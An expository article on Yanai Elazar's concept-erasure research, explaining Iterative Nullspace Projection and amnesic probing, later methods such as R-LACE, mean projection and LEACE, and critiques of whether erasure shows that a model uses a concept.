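# Yanai Elazar's work on concept erasure and its influence on interpretability research

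## How INLP and amnesic probing work

Concept erasure means changing the vectors inside a neural network so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes or the part of speech of a word. Some researchers want hiring or lending systems to make decisions without access to a sensitive attribute. Others want to know what a network relies on, so they remove a property and see how the output changes. Yanai Elazar worked on both problems as a doctoral student at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. His two best-known papers on the subject share three authors and use the same algorithm.

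The algorithm is Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP). Shauli Ravfogel, Elazar, Hila Gonen, Michael Twiton and Yoav Goldberg presented it in *Null It Out* at a computational linguistics conference in July 2020, with Ravfogel as first author and Elazar as second. *Amnesic Probing*, published in March 2021, turned INLP into a test of what a model uses. Elazar led that paper and wrote it with Ravfogel, Alon Jacovi and Goldberg. An earlier version from 2020 was titled *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, where "POS" stands for part of speech.

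### Representations and probes

A language model turns each word of a text into a list of numbers, called the word's representation, and recomputes it at each layer. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe a model whose smaller version has 12 layers and gives each word 768 numbers, so each representation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. Training hides about 15% of the words, and BERT learns to predict them from the surrounding words. A final word-prediction layer turns the last representation into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.

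A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's representations after the model itself has been trained. Most probes are linear. A linear probe has a row of weights for each label. It multiplies each number in the representation by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and picks the label with the highest total. If a linear probe can tell nouns from verbs in sentences outside its training data, then the representations contain information about part of speech that can be extracted.

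A probe can score highly on a concept that the model ignores completely. BERT, for example, might encode part-of-speech information in its vectors but never use it to predict a word. Elazar and colleagues addressed this difference between encoding and use in their 2021 paper, and two earlier results supported the distinction. John Hewitt and Percy Liang had shown in 2019 that a probe can beat chance on labels with no linguistic meaning, and Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues had found in 2020 that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

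### An earlier attempt with adversarial training

Elazar had already faced the problem of removing information from representations in earlier work on fairness. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets to predict sentiment, or whether a tweet mentioned another user, and tried to keep the author's race, gender and age out of the representations. They used adversarial training, which was then the standard method. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the attribute from the representations, while the main network is trained to make the adversary fail.

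Adversarial training appeared to work, since the adversary ended up at around 50% accuracy, which is chance on the balanced data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the main network and trained a fresh classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same representations. It recovered the attributes with 56.0% to 63.1% accuracy. For race in the sentiment task, adversarial training lowered the fresh classifier's accuracy from 64.5% to 56.0%, so it had removed part of the information. On tweets that had played no part in the training, however, the accuracy was 59.7%. They advised researchers to distrust the adversary's own score and check with a separately trained classifier.

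In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, found that the gender and age classifiers dropped to about chance on most new samples of text, which suggests that the classifiers had learned incidental patterns in one dataset. They did not retest race, and they call their result orthogonal to the main point of the 2018 paper, that adversarial removal can fail. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tried several removal methods on tabular data and chest X-rays and concluded that most well-known ones still fail to remove demographic information. They also warn that decoding an attribute above chance does not show that the model uses it.

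### Iterative Nullspace Projection

INLP modifies a network's existing representations in a loop, without an adversary and without retraining the network. It aims for linear guarding, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than always guessing the most common label.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label (a two-way concept needs only a single row).
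2. Find the nullspace of W, which is the set of all vectors x for which Wx = 0. Every weighted sum that the probe computes on such a vector comes out as zero.
3. Replace each representation x by Px, the nearest point to x inside the nullspace. Now WPx = 0 for every x, and this particular probe is useless.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and repeat. Stop when the new probe does about as well as the constant guess.

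For a two-way concept, the matrix is P = I − wwᵀ, where w is the probe's single row of weights, scaled to length one, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying x by P subtracts the part of x that lies along w and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, in two dimensions with w = (1, 0), the point (3, 2) moves to (0, 2).

INLP repeats the projection because one is rarely enough. Several directions in the space can each encode part of the same concept, so after the first is removed, a new probe finds another. Ravfogel and colleagues prove for the two-class case that, under mild conditions on the training, each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones. The projections therefore combine into one matrix that projects onto the part of the space where all the probes fail.

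They also argue that the damage is small. Projecting to the nearest point disturbs distances less than any other projection onto the same nullspace, and the distance between two vectors changes by at most their difference along w. But this guarantee applies to only one probe at a time. The loop does nothing to keep the number of rounds low, and each round can remove as many dimensions as the concept has labels. This weakness motivated the later erasure methods.

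The first test used GloVe, an older set of word vectors in which every word has one fixed vector whatever its context. Ravfogel and colleagues took the line from "she" to "he" in that space, and picked the 7,500 words furthest towards each end plus 7,500 neutral ones. A linear classifier separated the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones with 100% accuracy, which is no surprise when the labels themselves come from a straight line through the space. After 35 rounds of INLP the figure was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The authors had expected something of the kind, since INLP promises only linear guarding, but 85% is a lot of gender to leave behind. (Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a curved decision boundary, managed only chance, so what survives depends on who comes looking and with what.)

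Learning the directions from data worked better than choosing them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, from pairs such as "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%.

A second test, closer to an application, was to predict which of 28 professions a person has from a short biography, using a dataset of 393,423 biographies. With BERT representations, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%. The procedure used 300 linear classifiers. Removing a concept with forty labels will reduce accuracy more than removing gender, which has two labels here, and this matters a good deal for Elazar's next work.

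### Amnesic probing

Amnesic probing applies an old method, the ablation test, to concepts. An ablation test removes a component of a system to see how the system's behavior changes. If BERT uses part of speech to predict words, then erasing part of speech from its representations should make the predictions worse. If they don't get worse, BERT was probably not relying on part of speech at that point in the network.

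In his slides for a 2021 talk at Google Research, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar describes how researchers first run text through the model, collect the representations, and train a probe to check that the concept can be extracted from them. They then erase the concept with INLP and verify that a probe can no longer extract it. Finally, they pass the altered representations to the word-prediction layer and compare its output with the original. Elazar also explains why the method doesn't use adversarial training. Besides being slow and unstable, adversarial training retrains the network, which raises the question of whether it is still the same model.

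A fall in accuracy proves little by itself, because any damage to the vectors might cause it. Elazar and colleagues therefore add two controls. The random-direction control removes as many directions as INLP did, but picks them at random. If accuracy falls as much as it did after the targeted removal, they conclude there is no evidence that the model used the concept.

The selectivity control tests whether INLP removed more than the concept. It restores the erased labels by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each representation, then retrains the part of the model that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the concept is enough to explain the drop. Elazar and his coauthors caution that INLP might also have removed unrelated information, and that the model might be using the labels to compensate.

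They tested six concepts on BERT-base. The first three are dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role (such as subject or object), and two versions of part of speech, a fine one with 45 labels and a coarse one with 12. The other three are named-entity labels (person, place and so on), markers for the start of a phrase, and markers for the end. The table shows results at BERT's last layer in the unmasked setting, where the word to predict is visible in the input, with accuracies as percentages. Before any erasure, word-prediction accuracy was 94.12% for the first three concepts and 94.00% for the others, which used a different dataset.

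| Concept | Labels | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal | After giving labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 41 | 738 | 76.00 (11.44) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.50 (13.22) | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.34 (31.76) | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
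| Named entities | 19 | 133 | 93.53 (86.09) | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 85.12 (59.25) | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 83.09 (58.51) | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that dependency labels, part of speech and named entities all matter for word prediction. I think the gap between the drop in accuracy from erasing a property and the drop from random removal is more informative than the first drop alone.

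It comes to 44 points for fine part of speech, 28 for coarse part of speech, 9 for named entities and 5 for dependency labels.

Unusually, erasing phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, by 0.21 and 0.32 points, even though a probe finds them easily. The authors suggest that BERT processes phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer uses them in the last one.

Across the six concepts, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance as measured by amnesic probing (rank correlation about 0.085, p = 0.871). With only six concepts, however, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test could have missed quite a strong relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model may not use information a probe can extract, since they had good probe scores but no measurable use at that layer.

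### Which words and which layers

Elazar and his coauthors repeated the experiment in the masked setting, where a mask token replaces the word and the model has to infer it from context. This is closer to how BERT learns. Accuracy started much lower, at 56.98%. Erasing coarse part of speech reduced it to 33.28%, compared with 54.55% for random removal. Erasing fine-grained part of speech reduced it to 6.01%, compared with 24.69% for random removal.

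The loss of accuracy varied widely across words. In *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78.01% to 4.28% and on determiners such as "the" from 82.29% to 16.64%, while accuracy on nouns fell by less than nine points. In the sentences that the authors inspected, BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number of predictions that were nouns or verbs rose from 200 to 3,982. This is the sort of mistake I would expect from a model without information about which kind of word belongs in a slot, and I find it more persuasive than the overall accuracy.

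Researchers can also erase a property at an earlier layer and let the rest of the network run as usual. In the unmasked setting, erasing coarse part of speech had its largest effect at layer 11, with a loss of 40.99 points. This conflicts with a well-known account by Ian Tenney and colleagues, who probed the larger version of BERT and placed part of speech in its early layers. In the masked setting, layer 12 and the layers around layer 3 mattered most.

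Results for the middle layers are harder to interpret because INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild a concept from what remains. When the authors erased coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers in the unmasked setting, probes on the layers above lost only about 6 to 13 points. An erasure at layer 11 leaves only one layer that could rebuild the concept, which may account for some of the peak. The number of directions removed also varied between experiments, and the authors did not control for it.

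### 738 directions out of 768

The most serious weakness, visible in the paper's own tables, is how much INLP removes. To erase dependency labels in the unmasked setting, it removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reruns part of the experiment with gentler methods. It explains that each round of INLP removes up to one direction per label, so 20 rounds with 41 labels can remove as many as 820. By the same arithmetic, 738 directions correspond to 18 rounds.

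If all 738 directions are independent, removing them leaves 30 dimensions. Hardly any model could predict words from so few, whatever the directions had encoded. Removing the directions INLP found lowered accuracy by 87 points, to 7.05%, but removing random directions also lowered it by about 82 points, to 12.31%.

In the masked setting, the count of removed directions for dependency labels reached 820, more than the number of dimensions in the space. Targeted and random removal both gave an accuracy of 4.67%, and Elazar and colleagues note beside the table that all the information had been removed. By their own rule, this result is not evidence that BERT uses dependency labels.

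The selectivity control supports the same conclusion. When the dependency labels were added back, accuracy in the unmasked setting recovered only to 73.78%, and the authors accept that INLP must have removed unrelated features too, partly because it removed so many directions. Fine part of speech recovered to 92.68%, about five points short of the appropriate baseline. That baseline is 3 to 4 points above the original 94.12%, because adding the labels to intact representations and retraining raises accuracy by that much. Coarse part of speech has the best results on both controls. INLP removed 264 directions, random removal did little harm, and accuracy recovered fully once the labels were added back.

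Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP removes a different share of the space for each concept, so they do not rank the concepts by importance. In the discussion that closes *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, they point out that a linear classifier can rely on any feature that correlates with the label. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so erasing the role may erase some of the position too. INLP therefore removes only an approximation of the abstract concept, and they ask readers to be cautious about causal interpretations. They add that amnesic probing could use other removal methods in place of INLP, including nonlinear ones once they exist.

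## From INLP to R-LACE and LEACE

INLP removed 738 directions to hide 41 dependency labels from a linear probe, although 40 would have been enough. Researchers found this in 2022 and 2023 through three methods, R-LACE, mean projection and LEACE, each of which fixes a flaw in INLP. Ravfogel co-wrote the R-LACE and LEACE papers. Elazar did not co-write the papers on any of the three methods, but the R-LACE paper thanks him for discussions.

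A toy case shows how INLP can remove too much. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, a and a + c, where a is +1 or −1 at random and c is the concept label, also +1 or −1 and independent of a. A linear probe can recover the label perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, so INLP removes the direction (−1, 1). The sum of the two numbers, 2a + c, survives, and a new probe can still predict the label from it 75% of the time. The second round removes the sum too, and nothing remains. Setting only the second number to zero would have hidden the label and kept a, because the first number carries no information about the label.

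### R-LACE and the single gender direction

Where INLP removes one predictive direction after another, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, search for the projection after which even the best linear predictor does badly. They write this as a game between a predictor and a projection:

min over θ, max over P in 𝒫ₖ, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ))

Here xₙ is a representation and yₙ its label, θ holds the predictor's weights, g⁻¹ turns the predictor's score into a prediction, and ℓ measures the error. The set 𝒫ₖ contains every orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The user fixes k in advance and can therefore control the damage, which INLP does not allow.

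The set 𝒫ₖ is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, so an optimizer that takes small steps immediately leaves the set. R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure) enlarges 𝒫ₖ to its convex hull, which contains all such averages. The hull consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and sum to a fixed value. Training alternates between a step on θ that lowers the error and a step on P that raises it, then moves P back to the nearest point in the hull. In practice, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

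For linear regression, where the label is a number, no search is necessary. The best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between the representations and the label. Without it, no remaining feature correlates with the label and the best prediction is a constant. INLP's first round removes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, the regression weights, which generally point somewhere else. This is the proof that INLP does not find the smallest subspace. The extra factor corrects for correlations among the features, which helps with prediction but is a mistake in erasure. In the toy case the two directions are (0, 1) and (−1, 1). (INLP is optimal for some other objectives, including partial least squares.)

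The evidence for classification is experimental. Ravfogel and colleagues reused the biographies from *Null It Out*. They kept BERT frozen, compressed its representations to 300 dimensions, erased gender, and retrained a linear classifier to predict professions. The classifier's accuracies are percentages.

| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32 | 79.14 |
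| R-LACE | 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 |
| INLP | 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 |

Always guessing the more common gender is 53.52% accurate, so R-LACE reached linear guarding by removing one direction, while INLP had to remove about 100. The number of directions removed doesn't fully explain the loss in profession accuracy, since R-LACE could remove 100 and still lose less than two points. Removing 100 directions with INLP also did little harm when BERT had first been fine-tuned on the profession task, lowering accuracy by only 0.14 points.

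In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had believed that encoding gender requires many directions, because INLP kept finding new ones. On the same GloVe data, R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50% by removing one direction, while INLP still left it above chance after removing 20. The extra directions were real, but they reflected how INLP works more than how the space encodes gender, because each round left part of the gender difference for the next probe to find.

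The same paper reports a more severe failure of adversarial training than Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT against an adversary whose accuracy ended close to chance, but newly trained classifiers then recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

### Mean projection and the extra rounds of INLP

Later in 2022, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues) proposed a simpler repair. It traced INLP's trouble to the classifier INLP usually trains, a support vector machine. That classifier draws its boundary using the points nearest to the other class, so words in the middle of a class have no influence on it. The paper's method, mean projection, uses every point. It computes the difference w between the average representations of the two classes and projects every representation along w, so that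 the averages coincide. A concept with n labels needs n − 1 such projections.

On GloVe embeddings, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, a level INLP reached after 14 rounds. Mean projection also disturbed the embedding space less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, compared with 43 after 35 rounds of INLP.

Two results still favoured INLP. Its 35 rounds had raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, and had lowered scores on some tests of gender stereotypes more than mean projection did. Perhaps the later rounds were removing subtler traces of gender.

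Haghighatkhah and colleagues tested this by replacing the later rounds with random projections. One mean projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average correlation of 0.478, close to INLP's. Random projections alone gave 0.447, which is nearly two-thirds of the rise. Most of the improvement also came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could detect hardly any gender information. On the stereotype tests, random projections after the first targeted step gave results similar to INLP's, but random projections from the start did not reduce the bias. So most of INLP's effect after the first few rounds came from removing dimensions, regardless of what they encoded.

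This is a serious problem for amnesic probing, and the authors recommend that such studies switch to mean projection. Two of them, Fokkens and Sommerauer, later did so in the 2025 rerun of Elazar's experiment. Mean projection is sensitive to outliers, because a few can pull an average away from most of its class. The paper offers a version based on a multidimensional median, with a worst-case guarantee, but it is too slow to compute exactly in hundreds of dimensions.

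Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced a closely related method, Spectral Attribute removaL (SAL), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL uses a matrix decomposition to find the directions that covary most with the concept, then projects them out.

### Why equal averages are enough

Mean projection already worked well, and *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for linear guarding.

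One half of the proof relies on the fact that a linear predictor's average score on a class equals its score on the class average. With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers, spreading the scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. A predictor therefore does no better on the real data than it would if every point sat at its class average. If the class averages are all equal, those points would be identical, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. The other half shows that if the averages differ, a constant guess is not optimal, because adjusting it slightly in the direction of the difference lowers the cross-entropy.

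A short identity restates the condition in terms of covariance. Let Zⱼ be 1 when the label is j and 0 otherwise. Then

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) · (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

Every label has a nonzero probability, so its covariance with the representation is zero exactly when the class average equals the overall average. An affine edit, x ↦ Px + b, therefore achieves linear guarding if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of covariances between the representation and the labels. The differences among k class averages span at most k − 1 directions, which is at most one for two genders and 40 for 41 dependency labels. It also follows that mean projection already achieved linear guarding, as did SAL when it removed every direction that covaries with the label, and that the two methods are the same for a two-way concept.

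The guarantee covers a classifier's loss, but not its accuracy. For example, if a feature has the values −1, −1 and 2 in one class and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, both averages are zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies four of the six points correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks one class above another, can also stay above chance when the averages are equal.

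### The smallest edit

Many edits satisfy the condition, including the useless one that sends every point to zero. LEACE (Least-Squares Concept Erasure) is the one that changes the data least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, W is a matrix that whitens the data, its pseudoinverse W⁺ undoes the whitening, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. The calculation has three steps.

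1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by W, so that the features are uncorrelated and every direction has the same variance.
2. Project: keep only the part of the whitened vector that covaries with the label.
3. Unwhiten: multiply by W⁺ to return to the original scale, and subtract the result from x.

The result is generally an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant instead of straight down onto the remaining subspace. INLP's orthogonal projections distort the representations least when that subspace is fixed. But linear guarding only determines which directions must be removed, so LEACE can also optimize the subspace onto which the points are projected.

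Belrose and colleagues illustrate the gain with much the same toy case as above. An orthogonal projection turns (a, a + c) into (a, 0), an average squared change of 2, while LEACE turns it into (a, a), an average squared change of 1. Because the first coordinate correlates with the second, LEACE can use it to restore the harmless part of the second, a, which the projection discards along with c.

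LEACE needs only averages and covariances, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE on the biographies. After erasure, profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

Two variants allow even smaller edits. EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose worked on LEACE, describes an "oracle" version that uses each input's true label. With two equally common classes, it moves each point towards the other class by half the difference between the class averages. Because the edit depends on the label, it can leave a nonlinear trace of the label behind, and networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than those trained on the original data. Another EleutherAI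 post derives the smallest edit when any function of the representation is allowed, but this edit requires estimating how likely each label is for a given representation, which is hard in high dimensions.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a concept at every layer would stop later layers from rebuilding it, at least in linearly readable form, but with INLP the accumulated damage reduces the output to gibberish. LEACE does less damage, so it can be tried at every layer. In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues fit an eraser at the first layer, apply it, pass the altered representations to the next layer, and fit the next eraser on the result. They fit the erasers in this order because each edit changes the inputs to all later layers.

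They scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. The table gives the error in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Random erasure removes a random subspace of the same size at each layer. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

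| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
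| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues take these results as strong evidence that the models rely on linearly encoded part of speech. They attribute SAL's higher error to collateral damage, since both erasers remove all the linear information, and note that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the effect of part of speech. LEACE may also lead to an overestimate, because three of the four Pythia models did worse after scrubbing than the predictor that ignores context, and losing part of speech alone should hardly make a model worse than that.

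### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

Like INLP, its three successors only prevent linear classifiers from recovering the erased concept. After R-LACE removed one direction from GloVe, a small neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary both predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. After mean projection, a similar network reached 81.6%.

Linear erasure can leave nonlinear information about a concept, which matters for amnesic probing because the layers above the erasure are nonlinear and might use it. Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks store many features in linear subspaces, in which case linear erasure may remove much of what those layers use. They doubt that a general nonlinear eraser can avoid doing damage unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the concept in encrypted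 form.

After equalizing the classes' averages, the obvious next step is to equalize their covariances too. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived the smallest edit that does this and applied it to image datasets. Because the edit transforms each class differently, it can backfire, as the oracle version of LEACE can. Two modern image classifiers learned slowly on the edited images for about 16 passes through the data, then improved sharply and ended with a lower loss than on the originals. Quirke and Belrose call the known quadratic methods unreliable.

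Other researchers try to match the whole distribution. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection until the classes have nearly the same distribution after it, and they get their best results by applying a version of LEACE first. On the biographies, the accuracy of nonlinear gender classifiers fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, but profession accuracy also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. The projection kept only 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, a loss on the scale of INLP's. Keeping 50 lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, did no better, with profession accuracies of 55.6% and 51.4%.

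How much erasure reduces accuracy on other tasks depends on the concept and the model. Erasing race from tweets with FaRM and KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy by only about two points. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces a method that erases a concept in many small steps, each of which reduces a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence on it. After erasure, the most successful of several nonlinear classifiers recovered the concept at roughly chance level, compared with 8 to 14 points above chance for the best earlier methods. With representations from a DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, removing gender lowered profession accuracy only slightly. Akbari and colleagues infer that the loss of accuracy mostly reflects how a particular model entangles the two properties.

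In October 2026, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) again reduced how much other information is lost in erasure. It trains an encoder that compresses a representation into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the representation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not need to contain it, and a penalty on statistical dependence between the code and the label removes it. On BERT representations of biographies, when gender could be predicted from the code with about 56% accuracy, profession could still be predicted with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% when it used profession labels.

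Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no classifier of any kind can recover the concept from the code, and the code keeps all other information. The theorem assumes that this other information is already independent of the concept in the original representation. Gender and profession are not independent in these biographies, and training does not guarantee that both conditions are met.

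This method is also difficult to use for amnesic probing. The rest of a frozen network cannot process the code, and the decoder needs a label to turn it back into a representation the network can process. The network then receives a representation with the concept set to a chosen value, which is a different experiment from removing the concept.

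## Whether a drop in performance shows that the model used the concept

In amnesic probing, researchers erase a concept and, if the model's accuracy drops, infer that the model used it. This inference fails when the erasure also removes something else the model needs. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that INLP removes such information whenever the concept is correlated with the task, because it relies on a probe to find the concept.

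### Why a probe uses features it does not need

A probe that predicts gender from a biography will use the person's profession if that raises its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that the probe may use profession even when the gender features alone give 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, such as INLP's usual support vector machine, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when a straight boundary can separate the classes. The proof makes three main assumptions:

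- The network is frozen and its representation is disentangled, so some of the numbers depend only on the concept and the rest only on the task.
- The concept's own numbers separate the concept labels perfectly.
- Among the points closest to the boundary, the task's numbers would separate the concept labels too.

The task and the concept only have to be correlated among the points closest to the probe's boundary, which may be few. If they are, tilting the boundary slightly, so that the probe gives some weight to the task features, moves each of these points further from it. The tilt also reduces the weight on the concept's own features, but for a small angle θ the gain in distance is proportional to θ and the loss to θ², so a small enough tilt always widens the margin. For example, if the closest points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with the concept as the first coordinate and the task as the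 second, an untilted boundary is at distance 1 from each point and a diagonal one is at distance 1.41.

INLP then removes the tilted direction, which damages the task features and leaves part of the concept mixed in with them. Kumar and colleagues show that later projections cannot undo the mixing, and that enough rounds can shrink every vector to zero.

### Tests on classifiers that ignore the concept

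Nobody knows in advance which concepts BERT uses, so experiments on BERT cannot show directly whether amnesic probing gives the right answer. Kumar and colleagues instead built clean classifiers, which do not use the concept, by training each one on examples that all had the same value of the concept. Using the concept therefore could not improve the classifier's predictions during training. A correct erasure should leave a clean classifier unchanged.

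One test used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task was to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The concept was the presence of a negation word, such as "nobody" or "never", because these words are more common in contradictions. The researchers varied how often the contradiction and negation labels matched, starting from 50%, which means no correlation. They then ran INLP on the representations of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and kept the clean classifier fixed.

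INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation except zero. On two Twitter tasks modelled on those in Elazar and Goldberg's 2018 paper, it reduced accuracy to below 60%. Under amnesic probing, each of these drops would count as evidence that the classifier had used the concept, although it had not done so in any of these cases.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. The researchers could change the length and measure how the output changed. When the task and concept labels matched 80% of the time, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round of INLP. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before INLP, so the erasure had made the classifier depend more on the concept.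 Adversarial training had a similar effect on a clean MultiNLI classifier.

Kumar and colleagues' theory covers only frozen, disentangled representations. Their experiments don't rely on those assumptions, but they test only INLP and adversarial removal, on binary tasks and concepts. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. When they conclude that amnesic probing gives false results, they also consider only the drop in accuracy and leave out the method's random-direction and selectivity controls.

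### A worked example

A small example shows how much those controls help and what LEACE changes. The task t and the concept c are each +1 or −1, and they agree in 80 of 100 cases. The representation is the pair (t, c). A clean classifier uses only t and is always right.

INLP's first probe uses c alone, because giving t any weight would increase the probe's loss on the 20 cases where c and t disagree, so the first round removes exactly the right direction. But t still predicts c with 80% accuracy, against 50% for a constant guess, so INLP runs another round and removes t. No features remain, and the clean classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Even a perfect probe would not have prevented this, since INLP continues until nothing correlated with the concept is left.

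If t and c were two numbers among 768, removing two random directions would have almost no effect on performance, so the random-direction control would not reveal the error. The selectivity control does reveal it. When c is restored, a retrained classifier can guess t correctly only 80% of the time, and the missing 20 points show that INLP removed more than c. But if t and c agreed in 99 of 100 cases, accuracy would recover to 99% and the error would be easy to overlook.

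LEACE makes a single edit. In this example, it subtracts the part of each coordinate that c predicts linearly. The correlation between t and c is 0.6, so the first coordinate, t, becomes t − 0.6c, and the second, c, becomes zero.

| t | c | Cases | t − 0.6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 0.4 |
| −1 | −1 | 40 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | 1.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 10 | −1.6 |

The average is zero for both values of c, so LEACE has achieved linear guardedness. The sign still gives t in every case and the clean classifier is still 100% accurate, so LEACE avoids the worst of the damage that INLP caused.

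The size of the number, however, is 0.4 when t and c agree and 1.6 when they differ. A nonlinear classifier can therefore recover c perfectly, and the clean classifier's confidence now depends on c, though it did not before. Suppose the clean classifier is logistic and multiplies its input by 2. Before the erasure, it gives the correct label a probability of 88% in every case. Afterwards, it gives 69% in the 80 cases where t and c agree and 96% in the other 20. Its average cross-entropy loss rises from 0.13 to 0.30, so a researcher who measured loss would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used c.

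With noisy features, accuracy falls too, because cases closer to the boundary cross it more often. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* derives the size of this effect for normally distributed scores. Let β be the difference in how common one task label is between the two concept groups, here 0.6. If the task classes are equally far apart in both groups, linear guarding multiplies the distance by 1 − β for pairs of examples that follow the correlation and by 1 + β for pairs that go against it, which gives the 0.4 and 1.6 in the table. If the classes start two standard deviations apart, the chance of correctly ranking a pair that follows the correlation falls from 92% to 71%.

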